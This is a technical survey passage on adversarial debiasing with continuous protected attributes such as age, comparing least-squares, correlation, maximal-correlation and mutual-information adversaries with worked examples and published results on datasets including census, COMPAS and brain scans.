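When the protected attribute is a real number such as age, the adversary usually predicts a single value and is trained to minimize squared error. The Fairlearn toolkit does this for any attribute stored as a decimal. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2018 that their method applies "without modification" to continuous attributes. They also noted that if the adversary is a linear model fitted by least squares, defeating it shows only that the prediction has "no linear relationship" with the attribute among people with the same outcome. Equalized odds requires full independence, a much stronger condition.

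The difference lies in the proof. For a continuous attribute, the entropy argument works if the adversary can output any probability density. Zhang and colleagues treat a least-squares adversary as one that can output only a bell curve of fixed width,

q(s | ŷ) = N(s; μ(ŷ), σ²),

where the adversary chooses the centre μ(ŷ) and nothing else. Its cross-entropy loss is

E[(S − μ(Ŷ))²] / (2σ²) + log(σ√(2π)),

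which is lowest when the squared error is lowest. This adversary gains from Ŷ only if the mean of S differs from one prediction to another. If the mean stays the same while the spread or shape changes, its loss is the same as without Ŷ, and the entropy argument no longer establishes independence. The training procedure therefore needs no modification for a real-valued attribute, but the guarantee needs a different adversary, such as the density adversary that Louppe and colleagues had already used in physics.

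The problem does not arise when S is binary, because the mean of S is then the probability that S = 1, which determines the whole distribution. A mean age of 45, however, could describe a group in which everyone is 45 or one in which half the people are 25 and half are 65.

### Three ages

Suppose that a lender's applicants are aged 25, 45 and 65, in equal numbers, and that the model approves only the 45-year-olds.

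| Decision | Ages | Mean age | Average squared error of guessing 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | all 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Rejected | half 25, half 65 | 45 | 400 |

The mean age is 45 in both rows, so a least-squares adversary can do no better than guess 45 for everyone. Its average error is

⅓·0 + ⅔·400 ≈ 266.7,

which is exactly the variance of age among the applicants. By the adversary's loss, the decision reveals nothing about age, although age alone determines it. Raising the trade-off weight λ would not help, because an adversary that always guesses 45 gives the predictor no gradient to follow.

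Other adversaries would detect the dependence between the decision and age. One that outputs a probability for each age has a loss of log 3 ≈ 1.10 without the decision and ⅔·log 2 ≈ 0.46 with it. An adversary that predicts the squared distance from 45 instead of age would be right every time, because the decision determines that distance. The maximal correlation between the decision and age is therefore 1, its highest possible value.

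Real applicants' ages are rarely so symmetrical, but a predictor can still balance them through its choice of whom to approve. Suppose half the applicants are 25, 30% are 45 and 20% are 65, so the mean age is 39. If the predictor approves only the 45-year-olds, the adversary gains a small advantage, and its error falls from 244.0 to 228.6. If the predictor also approves 26% of the 25-year-olds, the mean age returns to 39 among both approved and rejected applicants, and the adversary's error returns to its maximum, even though no 65-year-old gets a loan.

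For a yes-or-no decision the condition is easy to write down. If r(s) is the approval rate at age s, the mean age is the same in both groups whenever

Σ P(S = s)·(s − E[S])·r(s) = 0.

Many very uneven approval curves satisfy this single equation. A more powerful adversary doesn't help, because any function of a binary decision is a straight line through two points. During training the adversary receives the predicted probability rather than the decision, which usually gives it more information. But it would still fail to detect a model that outputs 0.9 for 45-year-olds and 0.1 for everyone else, for the same reason.

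Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization*, make the general point about the 2018 method. Against an adversary that predicts S, training reaches its fairness optimum when E[S | Ŷ] = E[S], and for a continuous S this does not generally imply demographic parity. Their example, rewritten for a prediction and an attribute, takes S from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ and sets

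Ŷ = arctan(S²) + πU,

where U is a fair coin toss, 0 or 1. The prediction reveals S² exactly but not whether S is positive or negative. If μ = 0, the two signs cancel, the mean of S is zero at every prediction, and a least-squares adversary finds nothing. If μ is not zero, the correlation between the adversary's best guess and S is at least

√(1 − exp(−μ²/2σ²)).

Their bounds put this correlation between 0.14 and 0.28 when μ is a fifth of σ. It rises above 0.99 when μ is three times σ, because almost every value is then positive, so the missing sign hardly matters.

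A least-squares adversary detects nothing only when values above and below the mean cancel exactly. This would be a coincidence in unaltered data, but it is more likely in a model trained against such an adversary, because cancellation lets the predictor keep using information related to S without reducing the adversary's loss.

### The 2018 method on real-valued attributes

Zhang and colleagues tried their method on one real-valued attribute, the gender component of word vectors, with a linear adversary. Grari and colleagues later ran it on five datasets with continuous protected attributes, as a baseline for their own method. The table compares Zhang and colleagues' method with an ordinary network. The gap in means is the average distance between the overall mean prediction and the mean prediction in each of 50 bands of S. The last column is an estimate of the maximal correlation between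 Ŷ and S. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Dataset | Prediction quality, ordinary and debiased | Gap in means | Maximal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census | squared error 0.274, 0.727 | 0.059, 0.022 | 0.217, 0.165 |
| Motor insurance | squared error 0.945, 0.998 | 0.008, 0.004 | 0.200, 0.129 |
| Crime | squared error 0.384, 0.787 | 0.353, 0.063 | 0.731, 0.313 |
| COMPAS | accuracy 68.7%, 51.0% | 0.140, 0.010 | 0.325, 0.086 |
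| Credit default | accuracy 82.1%, 77.9% | 0.015, 0.004 | 0.089, 0.056 |

The method reduced dependence on all five datasets, so an adversary that makes one guess is still useful. In every row, though, the gap in means shrank by a larger proportion than the maximal correlation. On the census data, the gap fell by 63% and the correlation by 24%. Grari and colleagues report two other estimates of maximal correlation, which mostly show the same pattern.

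This would happen if the adversary removed differences in averages but left other kinds of dependence, though it could also happen if the model's predictions barely varied. The gap in means is in the units of the prediction, so it is small when a model gives everyone nearly the same score, while the maximal correlation ignores scale. An accuracy of 51% on COMPAS suggests that the model's predictions had become nearly uninformative. Grari and colleagues also caution that none of these measures is fully reliable, and they were promoting their own method. The losses of accuracy are large and inconsistent. On the census data, the squared error varied by 0.264 between runs, almost as much as the ordinary network's entire error.

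Their experiment with coloured digits avoids the need to estimate dependence. Each handwritten digit had its own typical colour in the training images, but colours were random in the test images, so a network that relied on colour would do badly. The protected attribute, S, was the colour, represented by three continuous numbers. The 2018 method raised test accuracy from 47.6% to 58.4% when colours varied least within each digit, and so predicted the digit best in training, but lowered it from 87.0% to 83.1% when they varied most.

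### Guesses that are wrong by a century

Squared error also causes a problem in training, separate from the definition of fairness. The encoder's objective is L_P − λ·L_A, and for a fixed adversary L_A has no upper limit. For the same three ages, suppose the representation Z is the applicant's age and the adversary's guess is Z, so its error is zero. If the encoder now adds 100 to every Z, the guesses become 125, 145 and 165, and the error rises to 10,000, about 37 times the variance of age. This greatly improves the encoder's objective, but Z still reveals every applicant's age. The correlation between guess and age is still 1, and the adversary could recover the ages by subtracting 100.

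When the encoder and adversary take turns updating, the adversary will make that correction and the encoder can shift again. This cycle may repeat without removing any information. The problem is worst for adversaries that receive the representation, because its values have no natural limits. A predicted probability has to stay between 0 and 1, which leaves less room to shift. Cross-entropy is also vulnerable, since a confident wrong prediction can make the loss arbitrarily large.

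The reply to this objection is that the loss is unlimited only while the adversary stands still. An adversary retrained to its optimum can always ignore Z and guess the mean, so its error cannot exceed the variance of S. More exactly, the lowest error it can reach is

Var(S) − Var(E[S | Z]).

Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti (2019), in *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning*, built a method on this fact. Their adversary and prediction head are both linear regressions, for which the optimum has a formula, so they substitute the formula into the encoder's objective and never train an adversary step by step. In one dimension the adversary's best error is

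Var(S)·(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between Z and S. The encoder then minimises a weighted difference between the best error on Y and the best error on S. This problem is neither convex nor differentiable, but Sadeghi and colleagues found an exact solution. They form a matrix in which directions that help to predict S count as positive and directions that help to predict Y count as negative, and keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are negative. The data thus determine how many numbers Z needs. A more flexible version first passes X through a non-linear kernel.

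On the Adult census data, the method compressed all the inputs into one number. A classifier using that number predicted income with 84.1% accuracy, against 85.0% for the raw data. A new attacker with 64 hidden units predicted sex with 67.4% accuracy, no better than always guessing "man". The solution removes the instability of alternating training, but its adversary is linear in Z even when the encoder is nonlinear, so it guarantees only zero correlation. A representation equal to 1 for 45-year-olds and 0 for everyone else would satisfy that condition.

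Grari and colleagues' comparison also includes this method. On COMPAS, the method cut the gap in means from 0.140 to 0.003, but the estimated maximal correlation fell only from 0.325 to 0.264. Accuracy was 54.3%, so the gap may again have shrunk partly because the scores were squeezed together.

### Training the encoder on correlation

Another solution keeps the trained adversary but changes what the encoder tries to achieve. Moore, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling and Simultaneously Removing Bias via Adversarial Neural Networks*, did this at Microsoft for a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements. Ads near the top of the page get more clicks, so a model trained on past clicks keeps promoting the ads that earlier models had placed high. Their S was the average click rate of the position in which an ad had appeared. The adversary minimised squared error as usual, while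 the rest of the network minimised

(1 − λ)·L_P + λ·Cov(S, Ŝ)²,

where Ŝ is the adversary's guess. Adding the same amount to every guess leaves the covariance unchanged, so shifting no longer pays.

Their simulation had two ad positions, and S took four values, the click rate of each position on each of the last two days. Always guessing the average of the four gave an error of 0.000782. Moore and colleagues used this as the ceiling for the adversary's error, and trained the adversary for 100 more passes through the data after the main training. As λ increased, the adversary's error rose above 0.00078 and eventually came back down to it, which suggests that at some settings the adversary was still short of its optimum after the extra passes. The best debiased models had an AUC up to 12.6% higher than the ordinary model's on a random sample of ads. On real data, with 500 million training examples,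 the AUC rose by 0.19% on randomly placed ads and fell by 0.03% on ordinary traffic. That exchange is worthwhile in advertising, but the gain is much smaller than in the simulation.

Covariance has a loophole of its own. If the encoder halves the scale of Z, a linear adversary's guesses vary half as much and the covariance halves, with no information lost. Dividing by the standard deviations closes it. Adeli, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Learning With Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias*, whose method became known as BR-Net, therefore used the squared correlation:

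min over θ_h and θ_f, max over θ_a, of L_P(θ_h, θ_f) + λ·corr²(S, a(Z)).

The adversary a looks for the function of Z that correlates most strongly with S, and the encoder tries to make that correlation vanish. The second term always lies between 0 and λ, so neither shifting nor rescaling the guesses has any effect on it. A later medical version of the method gives the training loop:

1. Update the encoder and the prediction head on a batch of examples so as to lower L_P.
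2. With the encoder fixed, update the adversary so as to raise the squared correlation on a batch.
3. With the adversary fixed, update the encoder so as to lower it.

That version used batches of 64 people. In a sample of that size, two unrelated variables have an average squared correlation of 1/63, or about 0.016, so the measured value never settles at zero.

Adeli and colleagues supply a theorem about the ideal adversary. S is mean independent of Z if and only if no function of Z has any correlation with S. One direction follows from

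Cov(φ(Z), S) = E[φ(Z)·(E[S | Z] − E[S])],

which is zero for every function φ if E[S | Z] is constant. For the other direction, take φ(Z) to be E[S | Z] itself. Its covariance with S equals its own variance, which is zero only if it never changes.

The theorem is correct, and it has a useful consequence for anyone who shares a representation: every prediction computed from Z, by any method, will be uncorrelated with S. It does not, however, make the adversary any more perceptive. Grari and colleagues prove that the function of Z most correlated with S is E[S | Z], up to a change of scale, which is also the best guess of a least-squares adversary. The two scores are therefore the same quantity in different units:

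max over a of corr²(S, a(Z)) = 1 − (lowest squared error) / Var(S).

The correlation loss gives the encoder a better-behaved gradient, but an ideal BR-Net adversary and an ideal least-squares adversary have the same blind spot.

### From mean independence to a fair decision

Adeli and colleagues conclude from mean independence that a binary prediction is unbiased. This doesn't follow, because the adversary predicts S from Z, so the theorem concerns E[S | Z] rather than E[Ŷ | S]. If E[Ŷ | S] were constant, the approval rate would be the same at every age and demographic parity would hold, since a binary prediction's mean determines its whole distribution.

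The example with three ages shows that the difference invalidates the conclusion. Let Z be 1 for the 45-year-olds and 0 for the others, and let the model approve people with Z = 1. The mean age is 45 at both values of Z, so no function of Z correlates with age, and the BR-Net adversary's squared correlation is zero. But the model approves all of the 45-year-olds and none of the 25- or 65-year-olds.

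The step is safe if S is binary too, because mean independence is then full independence. It is also safe if Z and S follow a joint normal distribution, where zero correlation implies independence. In other cases, a correlation loss ensures only that approval rates have no linear trend in age. A bank worried only about a steady bias against older customers might accept that, but the loss would not protect the youngest and oldest applicants from a model that favours middle-aged ones.

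### Brain scans and age

Adeli and colleagues tested BR-Net on synthetic data, on gender classification from photographs of faces, and on detecting HIV from brain scans, where the protected attribute was age, a real number. The 223 healthy controls had an average age of 45, and the 122 patients had an average age of 51. Ageing visibly changes the brain, so a network can score well by detecting older brains instead of signs of the disease.

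Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on patients and controls, rose from 71.6% for an ordinary network to 74.2% for BR-Net. The squared distance correlation between the representation and age, which is zero only when the two are independent, fell from 0.21 to 0.05. A network trained against a least-squares adversary reached only 64.8% balanced accuracy, worse than the ordinary network. That fits the concern about shifting guesses, but one result on one small dataset cannot show whether the cause was the loss or poor tuning.

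Debiasing usually lowers accuracy, but here it did not, probably because age was a misleading clue. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, checked this on the same 345 people with a revised method called CF-Net. They scored both networks again on 122 patients and 122 controls with matching ages, then split that group at its mean age of 50.4.

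| Balanced accuracy | Ordinary network | CF-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 71.6% | 74.1% |
| Matched ages | 68.4% | 74.2% |
| Matched ages, younger half | 59.7% | 69.0% |
| Matched ages, older half | 75.3% | 82.4% |

Unlike CF-Net, the ordinary network lost accuracy once age stopped being informative. The difference between the networks was not quite significant for all participants together (p = 0.068), but it was for the matched group (p = 0.035) and its younger half (p = 0.045). CF-Net detected 62.7% of the younger patients, while the ordinary network detected only 36.3%, apparently because it had learned to classify young brains as healthy.

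Zhao and colleagues also trained a new attacker from scratch on the finished representations. For controls it had not seen, its predicted ages had a correlation of 0.95 with their true ages when it used the ordinary network's representation, and 0.12, indistinguishable from zero, when it used CF-Net's. This is stronger evidence than most of the early fairness papers offered. But the new attacker still predicts a single age, so by itself it could not have detected a pattern like that of the three ages. Distance correlation and mutual information can detect such patterns, and they also fell, from 0.21 to 0.07 and from 0.13 to 0.02 respectively.

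Those two measures need careful reading, however. The ordinary network's distance correlation was only 0.21, even though the attacker could recover age almost perfectly from its representation. A value of 0.05 or 0.07 is therefore less reassuring than it looks, particularly with 4,096 numbers in the representation and 223 controls.

### Choosing whom the adversary learns from

CF-Net's main change was to train the adversary only on healthy controls. HIV speeds up brain ageing, so the effects of the disease and of age overlap, and an encoder that removed all signs of age across all participants would also remove signs of HIV. From controls, the adversary can learn only the signs of normal ageing. The resulting condition requires independence from age within one of the two diagnostic groups, which resembles equality of opportunity.

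A second experiment shows how much this choice matters. The task was to predict sex from the brain scans of 334 boys and 340 girls aged 12 to 21. S was a score for how far puberty had advanced, and girls scored higher on average. The table gives balanced accuracy for participants in earlier and later puberty.

| Adversary trained on | Everyone | Earlier puberty | Later puberty |
|---|---|---|---|
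| no adversary | 90.3% | 79.5% | 90.6% |
| both sexes | 83.0% | 74.1% | 87.3% |
| girls | 85.2% | 78.2% | 89.0% |
| boys | 88.8% | 87.8% | 93.0% |

Training on both sexes made the model less accurate and widened the difference between the two stages. Training on boys roughly halved that difference, from 11.1 percentage points without an adversary to 5.2. Zhao and colleagues explain that the boys covered the whole range of scores, whereas few girls had low ones. Such gaps are easy to overlook when the attribute is real-valued, but an adversary cannot learn what the attribute looks like at values that are rare in its training data. Zhao and colleagues add that if two groups do not overlap at all, for example if every patient is older than every control, no method can guarantee removing the bias using the data alone.

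A third experiment reversed the roles, with a real-valued target and a binary attribute. The network estimated children's bone age from 12,611 hand X-rays, and S was sex. The average error fell from 13.8 to 11.2 months when the adversary trained on boys and girls with matching ages. Mean independence is enough when the attribute is binary, so the result supports the training procedure but does not test its weakness with real-valued attributes.

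### Use by other groups

Soon afterwards, Ferrari and Bacciu (2021) published an outside comparison, but only with binary attributes. *Addressing Fairness, Bias and Class Imbalance in Machine Learning* tested BR-Net against their own loss function, which gives more weight to underrepresented combinations of Y and S. On synthetic data with 100 inputs and 100,000 training examples, they varied the difficulty of the task and how closely S tracked Y. BR-Net worked well in most of these settings. When the inputs held no information about Y except through S, however, it did better on the common combinations than on the rare ones, whereas a sound method would have been at chance on both.

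Ferrari and Bacciu also used brain scans from a large autism project. The task was to recognise a person's sex, and S was which of two scanners had made the scan. BR-Net's accuracy stayed stable however unevenly the sexes were divided between the scanners. Ferrari and Bacciu's simpler loss did about as well, and they report that it was two to ten times as efficient to tune and train as the more complex methods. Because S had only two values here, these results don't show how well the methods work for a real-valued attribute such as age.

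Medical researchers have continued to use adversaries for such problems. In 2023 *Equitable modelling of brain imaging by counterfactual augmentation* included CF-Net among its comparison methods, alongside models trained on artificially altered scans. In 2025 *Differential dementia detection from multimodal brain images in a real-world dataset* described a system that hides age, sex, hospital site and type of scan from its classifier. For each attribute, the encoder learns to make the adversary output the most common value in the training data, so that a CT scan looks like an MRI scan and a woman's brain like a man's. This fixed target replaces squared error or correlation as the guide for the encoder, and pushing the guesses ever further away does not help to meet it. For age, however, the adversary still outputs a single guess rather than a distribution, so representations that produce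 the same guess can still differ in other ways.

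## Adversaries that search for the strongest correlation, 2019 to 2026

A least-squares adversary looks for the function of the prediction that best matches the protected attribute, but it leaves the attribute itself unchanged. From 2019, several groups built methods that transform both variables and look for the largest correlation any pair of transformations can produce. This is the maximal correlation,

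HGR(Ŷ, S) = max over f and g of corr(f(Ŷ), g(S)),

where f and g can be any functions with finite, non-zero variance. It ranges from 0, for full independence, to 1, when some function of the prediction always equals some function of the attribute.

### Why both variables need transforming

Suppose half of a lender's applicants are 45, a quarter are 25 and a quarter are 65. The model gives 25- and 65-year-olds a score of 50, and gives each 45-year-old either 20 or 80 with equal probability. The table shows the share of applicants in each cell.

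| Score | Age 25 | Age 45 | Age 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| 50 | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| 80 | 0 | 25% | 0 |

The average age is 45 at every score, and the average score is 50 at every age. As a result, no function of the score correlates with age, and no function of age correlates with the score. But a lender that approves scores above 60 would accept half of the 45-year-olds and nobody of any other age.

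Transforming both variables reveals the dependence. Let f be the score's distance from 50 and g the age's distance from 45. Every 45-year-old has f = 30 and g = 0, and everyone else has f = 0 and g = 20. The correlation between f and g is −1, and reversing the sign of f makes it 1. A density adversary would also detect this pattern, but it has to model the whole distribution of ages at each score, whereas f and g each output a single number.

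### Singular values and density estimates

When both variables take only a few values, there is an exact formula. Baharlouei, Beirami and colleagues (2019), in *Rényi Fair Inference*, used a 1975 theorem by Witsenhausen. It starts from a matrix with one entry for each combination of prediction and attribute,

q(ŷ, s) = P(ŷ, s) / √(P(ŷ)·P(s)).

The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. The largest singular value of this matrix is always 1 and corresponds to constant functions, which carry no information. The second largest is the maximal correlation. In the lending example, the four non-zero entries are all about 0.71 and the singular values are 1, 1 and 0, so the maximal correlation is again 1.

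Baharlouei and colleagues train a classifier to minimise L_P + λ·HGR(Ŷ, S)². At each step they compute the best f and g from the matrix, then adjust the classifier. Because they solve the adversary's problem exactly, they can prove that if the objective is smooth enough, training approaches a stationary point, where the objective is nearly flat. Requiring the slope to be half as large multiplies the bound on the number of steps by 16. A stationary point may not be the best solution, but most neural-network adversaries lack even this guarantee.

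When S is binary, the maximal correlation is a least-squares adversary's score on a different scale. Transforming S adds nothing, because any function of a binary variable is a shifted and rescaled version of it.

The algorithm requires a discrete attribute. Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, wanted to protect attributes such as financial status without dividing them at thresholds. Instead of the maximal correlation, they penalise an upper bound on it. Write σ₁, σ₂ and so on for the singular values that remain after the constant one, in decreasing order. The maximal correlation is σ₁, while

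σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + … = χ²,

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the joint distribution of Ŷ and S is from the one they would have if they were independent. HGR² therefore cannot exceed χ².

Mary and colleagues estimate the distributions from each batch of training examples by smoothing the data with Gaussian kernels and evaluating the result on a grid. The resulting penalty has usable gradients and doesn't require training an adversary. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2020), in *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning*, object that the method scales poorly with the dimension of S. For example, a grid with 50 points per variable has 2,500 cells for one protected attribute and 125,000 for two.

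### Two networks in place of a density

Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki objected in *Fairness-Aware Neural Rényi Minimization for Continuous Features* (2020) that smoothing with Gaussian kernels is a strong assumption that may not suit every dataset. Their adversary consists of two neural networks. One computes f from the prediction, the other computes g from the protected attribute, and both train to maximise the correlation between their outputs. An earlier version, *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (2019), also included a network that estimates the chi-squared divergence, but the 2020 conference paper leaves that network out.

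They first tested how well the two networks estimate maximal correlation. They generated 500 pairs of numbers for each of four non-linear patterns, all with a linear correlation of zero and a true maximal correlation of 1 before they added noise. Without noise, the networks recovered the 1 on all four patterns. The density estimate and the randomized dependence coefficient, which uses random wave-shaped functions for f and g, gave values below 1 on the two most irregular patterns. With noise, the networks always gave the highest estimate.

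Functions that fit noise in the 500 pairs can give a correlation above the true one in the population, so the highest estimate may not be the most accurate. Grari and colleagues took it to be the most accurate because a restricted set of functions cannot exceed the best correlation in the data, which is true within the 500 pairs but not of the population.

Next they simulated a home insurer. Policyholders' ages were normally distributed around 40 with a standard deviation of 5. On average, 40-year-olds had the largest homes, and home size fell equally fast for younger and older policyholders. The cost of a policy depended on the building's size and age, but not directly on the policyholder's age. At any premium based on the building alone, 35- and 45-year-olds are equally common, so the average age is always 40 and a least-squares adversary would detect no dependence on age. The two networks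 estimated a maximal correlation of 0.62 for an ordinary model.

| Trade-off weight λ | Maximal correlation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 1,229 |
| 50 | 0.27 | 1,476 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 1,861 |
| 125 | 0.05 | 1,938 |

At the highest weight, the average premium was close to 226 euros at every age. The error rose by 58% because the size of a home affects its cost, and the model could no longer make full use of size.

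The same adversary can enforce a weaker condition if it is given Ŷ − Y instead of Ŷ. Grari and colleagues call this condition equalized residuals, and it requires the model's errors, rather than its predictions, to be independent of S. On US census data, enforcing it raised the squared error from 0.274 to 0.334, while enforcing demographic parity raised it to 0.526.

### Mutual information as the target

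An adversary can also estimate mutual information, which, like maximal correlation, is zero only under full independence. A method called MINE trains a single network T that receives both variables:

I(Ŷ; S) = max over T of E[T(Ŷ, S)] − log E[exp T(Ŷ, S′)],

where S′ is the attribute of another person chosen at random. The network learns to give high values to real pairs and low values to mismatched ones. The predictor then changes to make the two kinds of pair indistinguishable.

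Lee and colleagues draw on a result that connects these measures. If the dependence is weak,

I(Ŷ; S) ≈ ½(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …).

Maximal correlation measures only the strongest association, while mutual information and the chi-squared divergence combine all of them. Suppose one model has a single association of 0.1 and another has three of that size. Both have a maximal correlation of 0.1, but their mutual information is about 0.005 and 0.015. If the strongest association is zero, so are the rest, and all three measures are zero. The distinction matters for models that training has only partly debiased, which in practice is most of them.

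Lee and colleagues accordingly fit several pairs of functions at once, and criticise Baharlouei and colleagues for using one. For discrete data they need no adversarial training. They find functions of X that are informative about Y but not about S by calculating the eigenvectors of one matrix. For equalized odds they maximise

I(Z; Y) − λ·I(Z; (S, Y)) = (1 − λ)·I(Z; Y) − λ·I(Z; S | Y),

where the last term is the information about S that remains once Y is known. They report smooth trade-offs between accuracy and fairness on two discrete datasets and one continuous one.

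### The algorithm for representations

Later in 2020, Grari and colleagues applied the two-network adversary to the representation instead of the prediction, in the same paper that analysed the blind spot of least-squares adversaries. The network f receives all of Z, which has 64 numbers in most of their experiments, and g receives S, which may also have several dimensions. Each round of training has five steps.

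1. Draw a batch of b examples, compute L_P and update the prediction head to lower it.
2. Compute f(zᵢ) and g(sᵢ) for every example, and the mean and variance of each over the batch.
3. Standardise both sets of outputs by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A small constant added to the variance prevents division by zero.
4. Average the products of the standardised outputs, f̂(zᵢ)·ĝ(sᵢ), to get the batch correlation J.
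5. Update f and g to raise J, and update the encoder to lower L_P + λJ.

Without standardisation, the adversary could make J ten times as large by multiplying the outputs of f by ten, without finding any new dependence. Standardisation also keeps J between −1 and 1, so the encoder cannot gain endlessly by shifting Z, as it can against an adversary trained on squared error. The batch means and variances depend on the networks' weights, and Grari and colleagues backpropagate through them to avoid oscillations. Most of their batches had 2,048 examples, enough to make these statistics fairly stable.

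A remaining weakness is that the encoder lowers J rather than J². While the adversary's networks are fixed, the encoder can keep lowering J by making the correlation negative, which reveals as much about S as a positive one. The adversary can correct this by reversing a sign, but training may oscillate in the meantime. Baharlouei and colleagues avoid the problem by squaring the correlation.

Grari and colleagues prove that, with suitable networks, their estimate converges to the true maximal correlation as the sample grows. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible weights, but one gradient step per round may not be enough to find them.

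### A sine wave and coloured digits

Their toy problem has two classes of points in a plane and an attribute S drawn from a standard normal distribution. Class 0 is centred on (0, 0) and class 1 on (1, 1 + 3 sin S), so the centre of class 1 moves up and down as S changes.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% | 68% |
| Maximal correlation of Z and S | 52% | 5% |
| Maximal correlation of Ŷ and S | 30% | 4% |

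Without debiasing, the network g learned the sine function, up to scale and shift, without being given it in advance. With λ = 13, g could no longer recover the sine, and the classifier relied almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate, which S does not affect. If the classes are equally common, no classifier using only that coordinate can exceed about 69% accuracy. The loss of 11 points therefore came mostly from ignoring the other coordinate rather than from a failure of training.

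The next table gives test accuracy on the coloured digits described earlier, where the colour bias was strongest and weakest.

| Method | Adversary attached to | Strongest bias | Weakest bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | none | 47.6% | 87.0% |
| 2018 method | prediction | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| Maximal correlation | prediction | 57.1% | 87.9% |
| Mutual information (Ragonesi and colleagues) | representation | 59.2% | 87.7% |
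| Discriminator (Kim and colleagues) | representation | 64.5% | 90.0% |
| Maximal correlation | representation | 73.0% | 91.0% |

The new method was the most accurate at all seven levels of bias, though at the weakest level it led the method of Kim and colleagues, who designed the test, by only about a point. Maximal correlation did not help much by itself. When attached to the prediction, it was no better than the 2018 method at the strongest bias. The mutual-information result shows that attaching an adversary to the representation was not enough either. The published results also include the method of Adel and colleagues, but all the numbers in its row after the first match those in another row, apparently because of a copying error.

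### Five real datasets

All five real datasets have a continuous protected attribute, S. Two of the datasets describe places. The census data cover 74,000 US census tracts, with the share of children in poverty as the target and the share of women as S. The crime data cover 1,994 communities, with violent crime as the target and the share of one ethnic group as S. In the other three, S is a person's age, and the targets are claims on 36,311 motor policies, reoffending by about 7,000 people in the COMPAS data, and default by 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card users.

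Grari and colleagues tuned the trade-off weights so that the debiased models would have similar accuracy. The correlations below come from the randomized dependence coefficient, which none of these models was trained to minimize.

| Dataset and measure | 2018 method | Mutual information, on Ŷ | Maximal correlation, on Ŷ | Maximal correlation, on Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, squared error | 0.727 | 0.537 | 0.526 | 0.523 |
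| Census, correlation | 0.165 | 0.045 | 0.042 | 0.041 |
| Motor, squared error | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.971 | 0.962 |
| Motor, correlation | 0.129 | 0.069 | 0.066 | 0.067 |
| Crime, squared error | 0.787 | 0.782 | 0.781 | 0.783 |
| Crime, correlation | 0.313 | 0.201 | 0.171 | 0.173 |
| COMPAS, accuracy | 51.0% | 54.4% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| COMPAS, correlation | 0.086 | 0.141 | 0.101 | 0.067 |
| Default, accuracy | 77.9% | 80.1% | 79.9% | 80.8% |
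| Default, correlation | 0.056 | 0.066 | 0.072 | 0.047 |

The adversary on Z left less dependence than the 2018 method on all five datasets and predicted at least as well. On COMPAS its accuracy was 60.2%, compared with 68.7% for an ordinary network and 51.0% for the 2018 method. The comparison is cleanest on the crime data because the two methods' errors are almost equal there, and the remaining correlation is 0.173 with the adversary on Z and 0.313 with the 2018 method. These results fit the theory that the least-squares adversary had left dependence it could not detect.

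The choice between maximal correlation and mutual information mattered less, and the two gave nearly the same results on the census and motor data. The gap on COMPAS was larger, but the accuracy of the mutual-information method varied by 7.9 points between runs. Moving the correlation adversary from Ŷ to Z changed little on the three regression datasets, but on the other two datasets it reduced dependence.

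The earlier paper also compared the two-network adversary with Mary and colleagues' penalty. The averages were close, but on the motor and crime data the penalty's squared error varied by more than 0.1 between runs, compared with less than 0.02 for the two networks. Grari and colleagues say the penalty varied more because densities are hard to estimate from small datasets.

All these results come from the inventors of the winning method. They also appear to measure dependence only in the predictions, since the figures for the ordinary network match those in the earlier paper on predictions. If so, they do not show what a new attacker could recover from the 64 numbers in Z.

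### Too much freedom in a finite sample

The most basic objection is to the definition of maximal correlation, which always equals 1 in a finite sample where everyone has a different age (Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi, 2023, *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*). Let g map each age in the sample to the score of the person of that age. Then g(S) equals Ŷ for everyone, even if the scores are random.

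Every usable estimator therefore has to restrict f and g, and its estimate depends on the restriction. For the density method, this means the grid and kernel width, and for the two-network method, the architecture and training settings. An estimator misses real dependence if the functions are too simple, as a least-squares adversary does, and finds dependence that isn't there if they are too flexible.

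The estimators can also disagree about which model is fairer. Grari and colleagues measured each model's predictions on the crime data in three ways:

| Debiased model | Two networks | Density estimate | Random functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAFTR, the 2018 method of Madras and colleagues | 0.312 | 0.290 | 0.175 |
| 2018 method of Zhang and colleagues | 0.377 | 0.153 | 0.313 |
| Maximal correlation, on Z | 0.369 | 0.087 | 0.173 |

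Of the eight debiased models in the full comparison, LAFTR had the lowest dependence when measured by the two networks and the highest when measured by the density estimate. With a limit of 0.2, a regulator would pass or fail the same model depending on the software used to measure dependence.

The two-network estimate also varies from run to run. For the ordinary network on the census data, it averaged 0.212 with a spread of 0.094, while the random functions gave 0.217 with a spread of 0.004. In *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression*, Giuliani and Lombardi (2025) ran several estimators with 30 random seeds each and found that the two-network estimates fluctuated strongly. They argue that this variation could confuse decision-makers or force them to repeat every measurement.

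Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi raise two further objections that would apply even with unlimited data. Maximal correlation is positive even when only the spread of the predictions changes with age, and a lender may have a legitimate reason for letting the spread vary. It also ignores scale. If premiums rise in a straight line with age, the maximal correlation is 1 whether they go from 100 euros to 300 or from 199 to 201. This is a serious drawback for prices but an advantage for scores with a cut-off, because squeezing the scores together does not change who ranks above whom.

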